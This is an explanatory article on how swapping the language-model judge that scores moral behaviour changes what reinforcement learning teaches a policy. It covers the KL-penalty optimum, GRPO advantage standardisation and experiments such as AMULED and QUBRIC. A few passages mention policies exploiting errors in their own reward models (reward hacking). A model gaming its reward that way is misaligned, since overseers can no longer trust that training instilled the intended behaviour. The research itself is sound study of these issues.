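# How the choice of language model affects moral judgements used as rewards in reinforcement learning

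## How a language model's moral judgement becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to earn higher rewards. Usually a formula or a short program computes the reward, but some developers use a language model instead. They show it what the system did, ask whether the behaviour was ethical, and convert the verdict into a number. Different language models, and successive versions of the same model, do not always give the same verdict on a moral question, so the choice of model can affect what the trained system learns to do.

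The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains the basic loop of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat's actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives each action a probability at a given temperature. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. The algorithm then makes actions that scored better than average more probable and the others less so, and after many rounds the heater comes on when the room is cold. The thermostat learned this rule from the reward, without anyone writing it down, and would have learned a different rule if its thermometer had been faulty.

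When the policy is itself a language model, the prompt takes the place of the room temperature, and a whole answer usually counts as one action with one reward. The model has already been trained on a lot of text, so reinforcement learning adjusts its existing behaviour.

### Why ethics has no automatic checker

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by running code against tests or comparing a sum with the known result. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with Lambert's book, that these verifiable rewards work only where something outside the model can check the output. They add that even then the rewards capture only a narrow part of quality. No program can check in this way whether a lie was justified or a refusal was unkind.

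A reward that leaves out morality can also encourage immoral behaviour. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) marked every morally significant event in the source code of 25 text adventure games from the 1980s publisher Infocom, more than 400,000 lines in total. They then followed expert walkthroughs of the games and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. The player earns points for gruesomely killing a lizard in one scene, and none for helping an old man in another.

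People can judge answers in place of a checker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a network that outputs a score for any answer and is usually built on an existing language model (its base model). Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a strong language model costs less than a cent. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) therefore replaces the annotators with a judge, a language model prompted to score or compare behaviour. Liu and colleagues describe this in statistical terms as replacing the probability that a human prefers an answer with the probability that an AI does. How closely the second probability tracks the first has to be measured.

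Early results made it attractive to replace human feedback with AI feedback. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained dialogue models on each kind of feedback and had people rate the answers. The raters found 88% of answers harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% before either. This result covers only one family of judge models, Google's PaLM 2, and only harmlessness in conversation, which is much narrower than ethics.

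### Three places where the judge enters

One example can illustrate all three procedures. A user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. Answer A names an app that will do it. Answer B declines, because breaking into someone's network invades their privacy. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses this request to show a model criticising and rewriting its own reply. The procedures below are real, but the verdicts on the wifi case are invented to show the arithmetic.

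**Labelling pairs.** Here the judge works before reinforcement learning begins. In the method of Bai and colleagues its prompt contains the conversation, a principle (one of them asks which response is less harmful), the two answers as options (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The judge need not write anything. A program reads off the probability that the model gives to each option and rescales the two so that they sum to one. Say the result is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. That pair of numbers becomes the label, and the reward model has to learn scores *r* that reproduce it. In the standard formula,

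P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)),

so a label of 0.9 calls for a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, between the two scores. Only the gap counts, since adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. Constitutional AI used 182,831 comparisons of this kind for harmlessness, mixed with 135,296 human ones for helpfulness. After that the reward model scores answers that the judge never saw, and its scores drive the training. The judge's opinions reach the policy at second hand, fixed at the moment of labelling.

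**Scoring each answer.** A reward model can become less accurate during training, as the policy starts to produce answers unlike those in the labelled pairs. Lee and colleagues therefore tried training without one. In their direct version, the judge is told to rate one answer at a time from 1 to 10. The program averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. For example, if the judge gives answer B a probability of 0.2 for a score of 8, 0.5 for 9 and 0.3 for 10, the average is 9.1, which a linear rescaling turns into a reward of 0.8. If answer A averaged 1.5, its reward would be about −0.89.

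Many recent systems replace the single overall rating with a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge applies one by one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria attached to a prompt. A rubric for the wifi request might award three points for withholding any method of entry, one for explaining the objection and one for suggesting a lawful way to get online. Answer B meets the first two criteria and scores 4 out of 5. A judging prompt in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) is similar. For each rule of conduct, the judge records whether the answer followed it, the answer violated it, or the rule did not apply. *RUBAS* (2026) extends rubric rewards to the safety of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. A rubric narrows the judge's discretion but does not remove it, because a person or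 model still has to decide what counts as explaining the objection. Other projects still have the judge give an overall verdict without a rubric. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the policy writes moral arguments, and a small judge with four billion parameters decides how much reward they earn.

**Adding a shaping term.** Sometimes the task has a reward of its own, and the judge only corrects it:

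R = R_task + β · R_judge,

where β sets how much the judge's opinion weighs. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained language models this way on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which betraying the other player pays in any single round while lasting cooperation pays both sides more. The game supplied R_task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the other term by scoring the model's moral reasoning from 0 to 4, and β was 0.5.

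In the wifi case, a text game might award one point for getting online. If the judge labels the action "I break into my neighbour's wifi" immoral, the program deducts 0.5, the penalty that Hendrycks and colleagues used when they tried reward shaping. Breaking in then earns 0.5 and asking the neighbour for the password earns 1, so the policy learns to ask. If asking were impossible, breaking in would still earn more than staying offline, because the penalty is smaller than the point for getting online. If the judge did not label the break-in immoral, both actions would earn 1 and the reward would not favour either.

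### From Jiminy Cricket to general-purpose judges

The 2021 games study was an early attempt to give an agent an "artificial conscience". It fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small language model by present standards, on the everyday-morality part of ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios with moral labels. During play, the classifier's input was only the word "I" followed by the action, with no description of the scene. In the main method, whenever the immorality score passed a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of the action's value, which in effect banned the action but left the reward unchanged. Average immorality per game fell 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, and the agent scored about the same as before (3.64% of the available score, compared with 3.68%).

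The side experiments bear more directly on the choice of judge. When RoBERTa's penalty went into the reward, immorality came to 2.15. It fell to 1.26 when the researchers kept the penalty but replaced RoBERTa with the games' own annotations, which by construction contain no mistakes under the scheme used for scoring. RoBERTa had managed only 63.4% accuracy on a hard set of moral questions, and its errors evidently made the agent behave worse. The researchers also tried a judge with the same base model but different moral training, a RoBERTa tuned on the utilitarian part of ETHICS to estimate how pleasant a situation is, this time with the banning method. Overall immorality rose from 1.90 to 2.44, but the agent committed fewer of the gravest acts (0.040 per game against 0.054).

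Much of this work now uses MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenarios. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses classifiers to steer already trained agents on this benchmark as they choose actions, so their moral priorities can be changed without retraining. The older games are still used, for example in *Persona Dynamics* (2025), which compares agents with different personality traits. When the moral judgement is used as a reward, a prompted general-purpose model can now replace the specially tuned classifier, as in Singh's experiment.

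*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) showed that prompting a language model could be enough to produce a reward. The prompt, written for OpenAI's GPT-3, had four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective, an account of what the agent did, and a question asking whether this met the objective. A parser turned the reply into 1 or 0. One test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. Given a single example with a short explanation of why it was right or wrong, GPT-3 labelled new offers accurately, and the agents trained on its labels were about as accurate. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by 31.67% on average, and the agents' accuracy fell by 28.8%. Graded scores and rubrics have since largely replaced the yes-or-no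 reply, and far stronger models have replaced GPT-3.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first well-known use of AI feedback at scale and gave RLAIF its name. Its "constitution" was a short list of principles in plain language, including sixteen for the comparisons, with one picked at random for each pair. Reading off the probabilities of (A) and (B) has since become less common. According to Lambert, judges now more often write out their reasoning before choosing. Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI with an updated constitution. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing intended behaviour and has trained reasoning models to consult its written policies, a technique it calls deliberative alignment.

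Through all these changes, researchers paid little attention to which model was the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reviews work on rubric rewards and finds that researchers consistently treat the choice of judge as "a fixed implementation detail" and usually use a single model.

### Ability, values and noise

Two judges can score the same behaviour differently for three reasons, which a rough formula keeps apart:

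score = v(u(x)) + e.

Here x is the behaviour, u(x) is the judge's understanding of it, v is the standard the judge applies, and e is random variation. The judges may differ because of ability (u), values (v) or noise (e).

A weak judge might reward answer A for its friendly and practical tone and miss that the neighbour never agreed. More capable models make fewer mistakes of this kind. Bai and colleagues found on 438 test comparisons that larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest and harmless answer, and that the larger ones improved further when they reasoned first. A judge can also make this mistake because it lacks information, since even the most capable model could not tell from "I take the lamp" whose lamp it was.

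Now suppose the user needs the neighbour's wifi to call an ambulance. Two judges may understand all the facts and still disagree, because one gives more weight to consent and the other to need. For the Ultimatum Game, Kwon and colleagues modelled one user who rejects any share below 30% and another who rejects any share below 60%. The first would accept an offer of 40% and the second would reject it, though both understand the offer. Their prompt conveyed the user's standard, but a prompt that only asks whether an action is ethical leaves the judge to supply one. Singh, who did not validate the judge against human moral judgements, warns that the policy may then drift unnoticed towards the judge's own moral priors.

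Noise is variation in a judge's answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly. It can come from random sampling of the judge's words and from details of the set-up that shouldn't matter, such as which answer comes first. Lee and colleagues saw this position bias especially in smaller judges, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Noise tends to cancel out over thousands of answers, whereas a difference in values shifts them in the same direction every time. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but not very biased, and that AI preference data are the reverse. If so, consistent errors are the bigger worry with an AI judge.

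A single disagreement rarely shows its cause. Repeating the question exposes noise, and spelling out the facts can expose a failure of understanding. A disagreement that remains after both checks may reflect a difference in values, but it doesn't prove one. Research on human annotators faces the same problem, and Liu and colleagues note that annotators vary in expertise, attention, values and consistency. A common statistical remedy gives each annotator a reliability parameter and assumes that all of them share one underlying scale of better and worse. Under that assumption, an annotator with different values looks unreliable, and so would a language model judge.

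## How a difference between two judges turns into different behaviour

How much a difference between two judges changes the trained policy depends on how large the difference is, what the training algorithm does to the scores, and which answers the policy gives. Judges that disagree about every score can still train the same policy, while disagreement on only a few cases can lead to very different policies.

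### The optimum under a KL penalty

Training usually does more than maximise the reward. It also charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For a given prompt, the algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

(average reward) − β · KL(π, π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π favours answers that the reference rarely gives. The number β sets the price of moving away. (In the previous section β was the weight of a judge's shaping term. From here on that weight is w.)

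Lambert derives the solution in a few steps. Both terms are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where r(y) is the reward. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β. Apart from a constant, that is the KL divergence between π and the distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide, so π* is the best policy.

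Now let two judges supply rewards r₁ and r₂ for the same reference policy and the same β. Dividing one optimum by the other removes the reference policy and leaves

log(π₁(y)/π₂(y)) = (r₁(y) − r₂(y))/β + constant.

The log probabilities of the two trained policies therefore differ by the difference between the judges' rewards, divided by β. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) use this relation in reverse, treating the log ratio of two models' probabilities as the reward that would turn one model into the other.

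If the second judge adds half a point to every answer's score, the normalising constant Z cancels the addition and the policies are identical. Only the gap between answers' scores matters, as it did when a reward model learned from labelled pairs. In practice, reward models differ by more than a constant, as did the ten that *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained from one base model on the same 50,000 or so preference pairs.

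Take the user from the previous section who needs the neighbour's wifi to call an ambulance. Suppose the policy can either help or refuse, and the reference policy does each half the time. The first judge gives more weight to need and scores helping 0.2 higher than refusing. The second gives more weight to consent and scores it 0.2 lower. The odds of helping are then exp(0.2/β) under the first judge and exp(−0.2/β) under the second:

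| β | Probability of helping, first judge | Probability of helping, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |

The judges disagree by the same amount in both rows, but the two policies are hard to tell apart with a strong penalty and behave in opposite ways with a weak one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) stresses that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and notes that effectively only one solution is left when β is 0.001.

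The same arithmetic can turn a judge's slight preference into a policy that almost always follows it. If a judge that labels pairs assigns helping a probability of 0.6, the corresponding reward gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. If the reward model learns that gap exactly, the policy helps 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. If the judge assigned 0.4 instead, the policy would help 2% of the time at β = 0.1.

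The effect can be larger than the β in a configuration file suggests. Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one and continue training. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), *k* rounds of training with these resets have the same optimum as one round with β divided by *k*. Ten rounds at β = 1 would therefore move the ambulance example from the first row of the table to the second. In the paper's experiments, the two methods matched on the reward model's score, but resetting the reference gave better results on the true reward.

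Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that when two answers tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make the best policy jump from one to the other. Near-ties are likely in hard moral cases. Xu also proves that a bonus for randomness, of strength α, prevents the jump. For a single choice, an answer's probability can then differ between two rewards by at most the largest difference between those rewards, divided by 2α. When the reference policy gives every answer the same probability, as in the ambulance example, this bonus works exactly like a KL penalty. If each judge scores its preferred answer 0.1 and the other −0.1, the rewards differ by 0.2, so at α = 1 the limit is 10 percentage points. The actual shift, from 55% to 45%, is just under that. At α = 0.1 the actual shift is 76 points, but the limit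 is 100, which no shift could exceed anyway. The limit is even looser for tasks with many steps.

The resulting behaviour also depends on the reference policy. If it helped only 1% of the time, the first judge's gap of 0.2 would raise that to 7% at β = 0.1, and the gap would have to exceed 0.46 for helping to become the more likely answer. GX-Chen and colleagues observe that when a judge scores two answers equally, training leaves their relative probabilities exactly as they were in the reference policy, so the base model determines which answer is more likely on moral questions where the judge's scores are tied.

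### What GRPO's standardisation cancels

The optimum is where training would end if it ran long enough. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) determines the individual steps. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them, and the algorithm computes each answer's advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes the answer more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and zero leaves it alone. Here are some possible scores for four answers to one prompt:

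| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 9, 8, 7, 6 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 2, 6, 4, 8 | −1.34, 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 8, 7.5, 7, 2 | 0.78, 0.57, 0.36, −1.71 |
| 8, 6, 4, 6 | 1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 |

The judge in the first row is stricter than the one in the second and spreads its scores twice as widely, but the advantages are identical, so replacing one with the other would not change training. The judge in the third row swaps the best and worst answers, so training pushes the policy towards the answer the first judge scored lowest. If a judge gives every answer to a prompt the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

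GRPO cancels more of the difference between judges than the KL formula does. In the KL formula, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, but doubling every gap between rewards has the same effect as halving β. GRPO also removes differences in spread, before the reward is weighed against the penalty. Dr. GRPO, a variant Lambert also describes, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The first judge's advantages would then be 3, 1, −1 and −3, twice the size of the second's. The same change of judge can therefore be harmless in one training set-up and noticeable in another.

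Two judges can also reinforce different answers even when they rank the answers in the same order. The judge in the fifth row has the same ranking as the first judge, but it scores the first three answers close together and the last one far below. The low score pulls down the mean, so the third answer has a positive advantage and is reinforced, whereas the first judge's scores discourage it.

More extreme scores make the effect stronger. If the last score were −100 and the others 8, 6 and 4, the top three advantages would be 0.62, 0.58 and 0.53, and the policy would learn almost nothing about which of those answers was best. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G−1), or 1.73 for four answers. This limits the outlier's influence, but the outlier still shrinks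 the differences among the others. A judge that treats one kind of wrong as catastrophic could have this effect in every group where that wrong appears.

Only the fourth score differs between the first and last rows, yet all four advantages have changed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with real scores in *SetGRPO*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model with GRPO, kept groups of its answers fixed, and had the same grader score each group twice. A changed score shifted the advantages of the whole group, because the answers share a mean and a standard deviation. The researchers then computed the policy update from each set of advantages and found that the two updates could point in opposing directions.

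The size of the shift did not determine how much harm it did. An update multiplies the direction that makes each answer more probable by that answer's advantage, then sums the results. Swapping the advantages of two nearly identical answers barely changes the sum, while swapping those of opposite answers can reverse it. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that similar shifts had different effects at different stages of training. These effects all came from noise in a single grader. Two different judges would also differ in ability and values, and those differences do not average out.

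### Where the cancellation fails

GRPO's cancellation needs the raw scores to reach the formula unaltered and alone. Many systems break one of these conditions.

If a program turns scores into pass or fail with a pass mark of 5, the judge that gave 8, 6, 4 and 2 passes two answers, which get advantages of 1 while the others get −1. The judge that gave 9, 8, 7 and 6 passes all four, so the policy learns nothing from them. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that if a share p of the group passes, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1−p)), which is zero when everything passes or everything fails. Strictness also affects how strongly training reinforces each passing answer. In a group of eight, a single pass earns an advantage of 2.65, but if four answers pass, each earns 1.

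Clipping, which caps scores at a maximum, works similarly. With a cap of 7, the second judge's scores become 7, 7, 7 and 6, so its top three answers are tied. The first judge's scores become 7, 6, 4 and 2, which keeps their order.

**Adding another reward.** Suppose the four answers are moves in a game where less ethical moves earn more points, with task rewards of 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5 from the most ethical move to the least. Adding the first judge's scores gives totals of 8, 7.5, 7 and 6.5, so the most ethical move has the highest advantage, 1.34. Adding the second judge's scores instead gives 9, 9.5, 10 and 10.5, so the same move has the lowest advantage, −1.34. The judges were interchangeable on their own, but they train opposite behaviour when combined with this task reward, because the second judge's scores are too close together to outweigh the differences in points.

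Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when GRPO adds several unrelated rewards and then standardises the sum, each reward influences the advantage in proportion to its standard deviation. They also show the effect by training small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With plain GRPO, the Llama-based model's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model stopped using Japanese characters. A separate evaluator preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. Standardising each reward before adding them raised this to 68.8%. It also makes the result independent of each reward's scale, which is true of plain GRPO only when there is a single reward.

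The opposite problem arises when every attempt earns the same task reward. If all four attempts at a hard task fail, for example, the judge's scores are the only source of variation. The division then cancels the weight w, so a judge with a weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as one with a weight of 0.5. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves this for agents that earn a small extra reward for their predictions, provided that the extra reward accounts for most of the variation within the group. A developer who gives the judge a low weight as a precaution may find that the judge's scores alone determine the advantages wherever the task is too hard for the policy. An older theorem guarantees that shaping rewards of a particular form leave the best policy unchanged, but the paper notes that the guarantee does not hold when the shaping depends on the policy's own predictions.

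### Why average agreement can mislead

Suppose two judges agree about everything except white lies told to spare someone's feelings. The first scores a white lie 0.6 above any other answer, and the second scores it 0.6 below. The reference policy tells a white lie in 1% of its answers, so a developer who compares the judges on those answers finds that they agree 99% of the time. But at β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the first judge tells a white lie in 80% of its answers, and the optimal policy under the second does so in fewer than one in 10,000.

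Training also changes how often the two judges agree, even though the judges themselves stay the same. They now agree on only 20% of the answers from the policy trained by the first judge, but on nearly all the answers from the other policy, because it almost never gives the answers they disagree about.

Training takes time to produce different behaviour because, with four answers per group, only about 4% of groups contain a white lie at first. When a group contains one white lie and the other three answers get equal scores, GRPO gives the lie an advantage of 1.73 under the first judge and −1.73 under the second, however small the gap in scores. White lies therefore become more common under the first judge, so the judges' disagreement affects more groups as training continues, while under the second judge they become rarer and it affects fewer.

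An exact formula in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) makes the point general. Writing d(y) for r₂(y) − r₁(y), the distance between the two optimal policies satisfies

β · KL(π₁, π₂) = β · log(average of exp(d(y)/β)) − average of d(y),

with both averages taken over answers from the first judge's policy. If d is the same for every answer, the two terms cancel. Otherwise an answer counts only if at least one of the two policies gives it a noticeable probability. Agreement on a fixed set of test cases is informative to the extent that those cases resemble what the policies end up producing.

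For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds and changing nothing else. The models' accuracies on held-out summaries and dialogues had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time. During reinforcement learning on summaries, the team sampled new answers every 2,000 steps, and the reward models' rankings of them agreed less and less. Agreement fell most with a weak KL penalty. It fell partly because a policy learns to exploit errors in its own reward model that other models may not share. These were small models scoring everyday quality rather than ethics, but judges from different developers differ in far more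 than their random seeds.

Testing reward models on answers that the policy did not write can favour the worse judge. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated a strong reward model's judgements as correct and trained weaker models to imitate them. A model trained on a standard dataset ranked 76.2% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy it was meant to train. A model trained on the policy's own answers ranked 63.0% of the standard pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. A developer who checked only the standard dataset would choose the first model, although the second was more accurate on the answers that training would use.

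Razin and colleagues trained with an algorithm that, like Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. They found that a reward model has to separate the scores of the policy's likely answers clearly, as well as rank them accurately. The policy learned more slowly from a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers nearly equal scores than from less accurate ones. Across the reward models they compared, the true reward gained in the first pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with this separation and at −0.51 with accuracy on the standard dataset. The negative correlation is partly due to the perfectly accurate model, which was deliberately designed to give nearly equal scores, and they caution that the relationship can vary.

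How well a reward model's scores separate answers depends as much on the policy (the language model being trained) as on the reward model. The same reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's. In one study that used four public reward models to train several language models, the reward model that produced the best results differed from one policy to the next.

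## Experiments that change the judge and keep the rest fixed

The most direct way to find out how much the judge matters is to train the same starting policy several times with different judges, keeping the training questions, the judge's instructions and the algorithm fixed, and compare the results. Researchers have rarely done this on a moral task. The 2021 games study did it with small classifiers, and one later study did it with prompted language models in two simple simulated worlds. Researchers have done it more often for ordinary helpfulness, and a few experiments on moral training changed something close to the judge.

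### Five moral perspectives in one reward

In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) describe a system called AMULED. An agent first learns a task by reinforcement learning, with no reward for ethics. A language model then judges the agent's possible actions from five moral perspectives: consequentialist (which action has the best results), deontological (which follows moral rules), virtue (which shows good character), care (which looks after relationships) and social justice (which is fair). For each perspective, the model gives every action a belief score, and the scores add up to 1. A formula combines the five sets of scores into one, and the agent's reward for taking an action is that action's combined score.

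In this second stage the agent's reward is

reward = f(B) − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where B is the table of beliefs, f is the formula that combines them and π_ref is the policy from the first stage. The original task reward has gone. Only the KL penalty, and whatever credit the judge gives for progress, keep the agent working at its task. The researchers train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

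In the first world, Finding Milk, a robot crosses an eight-by-eight grid to reach some milk. The grid holds five crying babies and six sleeping ones, and the robot soothes a crying baby or wakes a sleeping one by entering its square. There are 3,432 shortest paths, so the robot can often be considerate without taking longer. In the second, Driving and Rescuing, a car overtakes slower traffic on a five-lane road for 300 steps. It should avoid collisions and change lanes as little as possible, but it can also rescue grandmothers trapped in the traffic by driving through their positions, which may risk a collision.

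The formula f comes from research on sensors, where engineers have to merge conflicting readings. Suppose a sleeping baby lies to the robot's right, the square above is empty, and both moves bring the robot closer to the milk. Four perspectives give moving up a belief of 0.7 and moving right 0.3. The consequentialist perspective gives 0.2 and 0.8. (These beliefs are invented, and the other two moves get none.) The program then works in five steps:

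1. It measures how far apart each two perspectives are with the Belief Jensen-Shannon Divergence. This is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies, where entropy measures how evenly a set of beliefs is spread. The result is 0 between any two of the four that agree, and 0.13 between each of them and the consequentialist.
2. It gives each perspective a credibility inversely proportional to its average distance from the others, and rescales so that the credibilities sum to 1. The consequentialist gets 1/17 and each of the others 4/17.
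3. It multiplies each credibility by *e* raised to the entropy of that perspective's beliefs and rescales again. The weights are now 0.053 for the consequentialist and 0.237 for each of the others.
4. It takes the weighted average of the beliefs, which is 0.67 for moving up and 0.33 for moving right.
5. It combines five copies of this average by Dempster's rule, part of a theory of evidence called Dempster-Shafer theory. When every belief concerns a single action, the rule multiplies the beliefs in each action and rescales. The reward for moving up is therefore 0.67⁵ / (0.67⁵ + 0.33⁵), or 0.97, and the reward for moving right is 0.03.

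The last step turns a moderate preference into a near-certainty, which makes the reward sensitive to the choice of language model. If the average belief assigned to moving up is 0.55 with one model and 0.45 with another, the rewards for moving up are 0.73 and 0.27. Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent. AMULED uses a single language model for all five perspectives, so the same error in reading the map may occur five times, and the formula counts each repetition as further evidence.

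Other formulas would turn the same beliefs into different rewards. A plain average gives 0.6 for moving up and 0.4 for moving right, and a majority vote gives 1 and 0. Taking the highest belief in each action across the perspectives, then rescaling, gives 0.47 and 0.53, so the robot would get a higher reward for waking the baby. Dubey and colleagues trained agents with all three alternatives. Their own formula mostly did best on the ethical sub-goals, though not on lane changes. How a program combines a judge's answers can therefore change the agent even when the judge stays the same.

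### Four language models as the judge

Most of the AMULED experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, the researchers also tried Mistral NeMo (12 billion parameters) and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion). They set the sampling temperature to 0 to limit random variation in the answers.

GPT-4o-mini gave the best results overall. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did well in Driving and Rescuing. In Finding Milk, its average performance was good on the ethical sub-goals, which concern looking after babies, but the agent it trained did not reliably reach the milk. The researchers did not trace the cause of this failure. It could reflect different moral priorities in the Llama judge, but the mistakes they did trace, in GPT-4o-mini, had a simpler explanation.

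GPT-4o-mini sometimes noted that a sleeping baby lay to the right and that waking it would conflict with its moral goals. It still recommended moving right because that led towards the milk, even when moving up also led there and disturbed nobody. The larger GPT-4o did better on a similar prompt. In the formula score = v(u(x)) + e, GPT-4o-mini's error is a failure of understanding (u) and gives little evidence about the judge's values (v).

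The prompts for the two worlds fit this explanation. In Finding Milk, the judge received coordinates and had to work out what each move would do. In Driving and Rescuing, the prompt stated the consequences, for example that a car one unit away in the left lane "will make you collide". The 70-billion-parameter Llama had trouble with the first kind of prompt and did well with the second. The worlds differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive. Still, an experiment that swaps judges to study their values would do better to state the consequences of each action.

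AMULED's comparison with "human" feedback doesn't show how close any of the four models comes to human judgement either, because no people judged the actions. Dubey and colleagues wrote randomised policies that followed ethical rules, such as favouring moves that achieve the sub-goals, and used the probability of each action as its reward. In the driving world, the agent trained this way rescued about ten grandmothers on average and had about four collisions. AMULED rescued more, so it outperformed one set of hand-written rules. The researchers leave ratings by people, including ethicists, to future work.

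### Swapping the judge when training for helpfulness

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, came closer to a clean swap, with language models as policies. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, using a rubric for each question. In one set of runs they kept the questions, the rubrics, the starting policy and the training settings fixed and changed only the model that applied the rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then evaluated all the policies on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, and PLawBench, a benchmark of Chinese legal reasoning:

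| Judge during training | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

All three judges improved the policy, and the smallest did as well as the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the evaluator, but this doesn't seem to have biased the results towards the policy it trained, which came last or joint last of the three on every measure. The researchers call the policies comparable, but on the hard prompts, training with the best judge added 3.3 points and training with the worst added only 1.8. Without repeated training runs, we can't tell whether that gap is due to chance.

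The judges also differed in ways the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewarded longer answers, so more answers from the policy trained with it reached the length limit. Qwen3-235B less often gave every answer in a group the same verdict, which matters because GRPO learns nothing from such groups.

The judges agreed as well as they did partly because the researchers tried to put the knowledge needed for grading into each criterion. For example, to apply the criterion "The response explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding", a judge only has to check whether the explanation is there. If the criterion just required a scientifically accurate explanation, the judge would have to decide what is accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared four judges with an earlier Claude model and measured agreement by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect and 0 is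 chance level). Average kappa was 0.72 on criteria that included the necessary knowledge and 0.61 on those that left more to the judge, although they had only 59 verdicts on the latter and more than 5,000 on the former.

For the wifi request, a criterion of the first kind might be "the answer says that the neighbour has not agreed". One of the second kind might be "the answer gives fair weight to the neighbour's interests", which judges with different values could apply very differently. Even if changing the judge has little effect under the first kind of rubric, it could have a large effect under the second.

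The judges in the swap differed in strictness. On 100 verdicts that people checked, Qwen3-235B wrongly passed 16 criteria and wrongly failed one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 18. GRPO's standardisation may have cancelled some of this difference.

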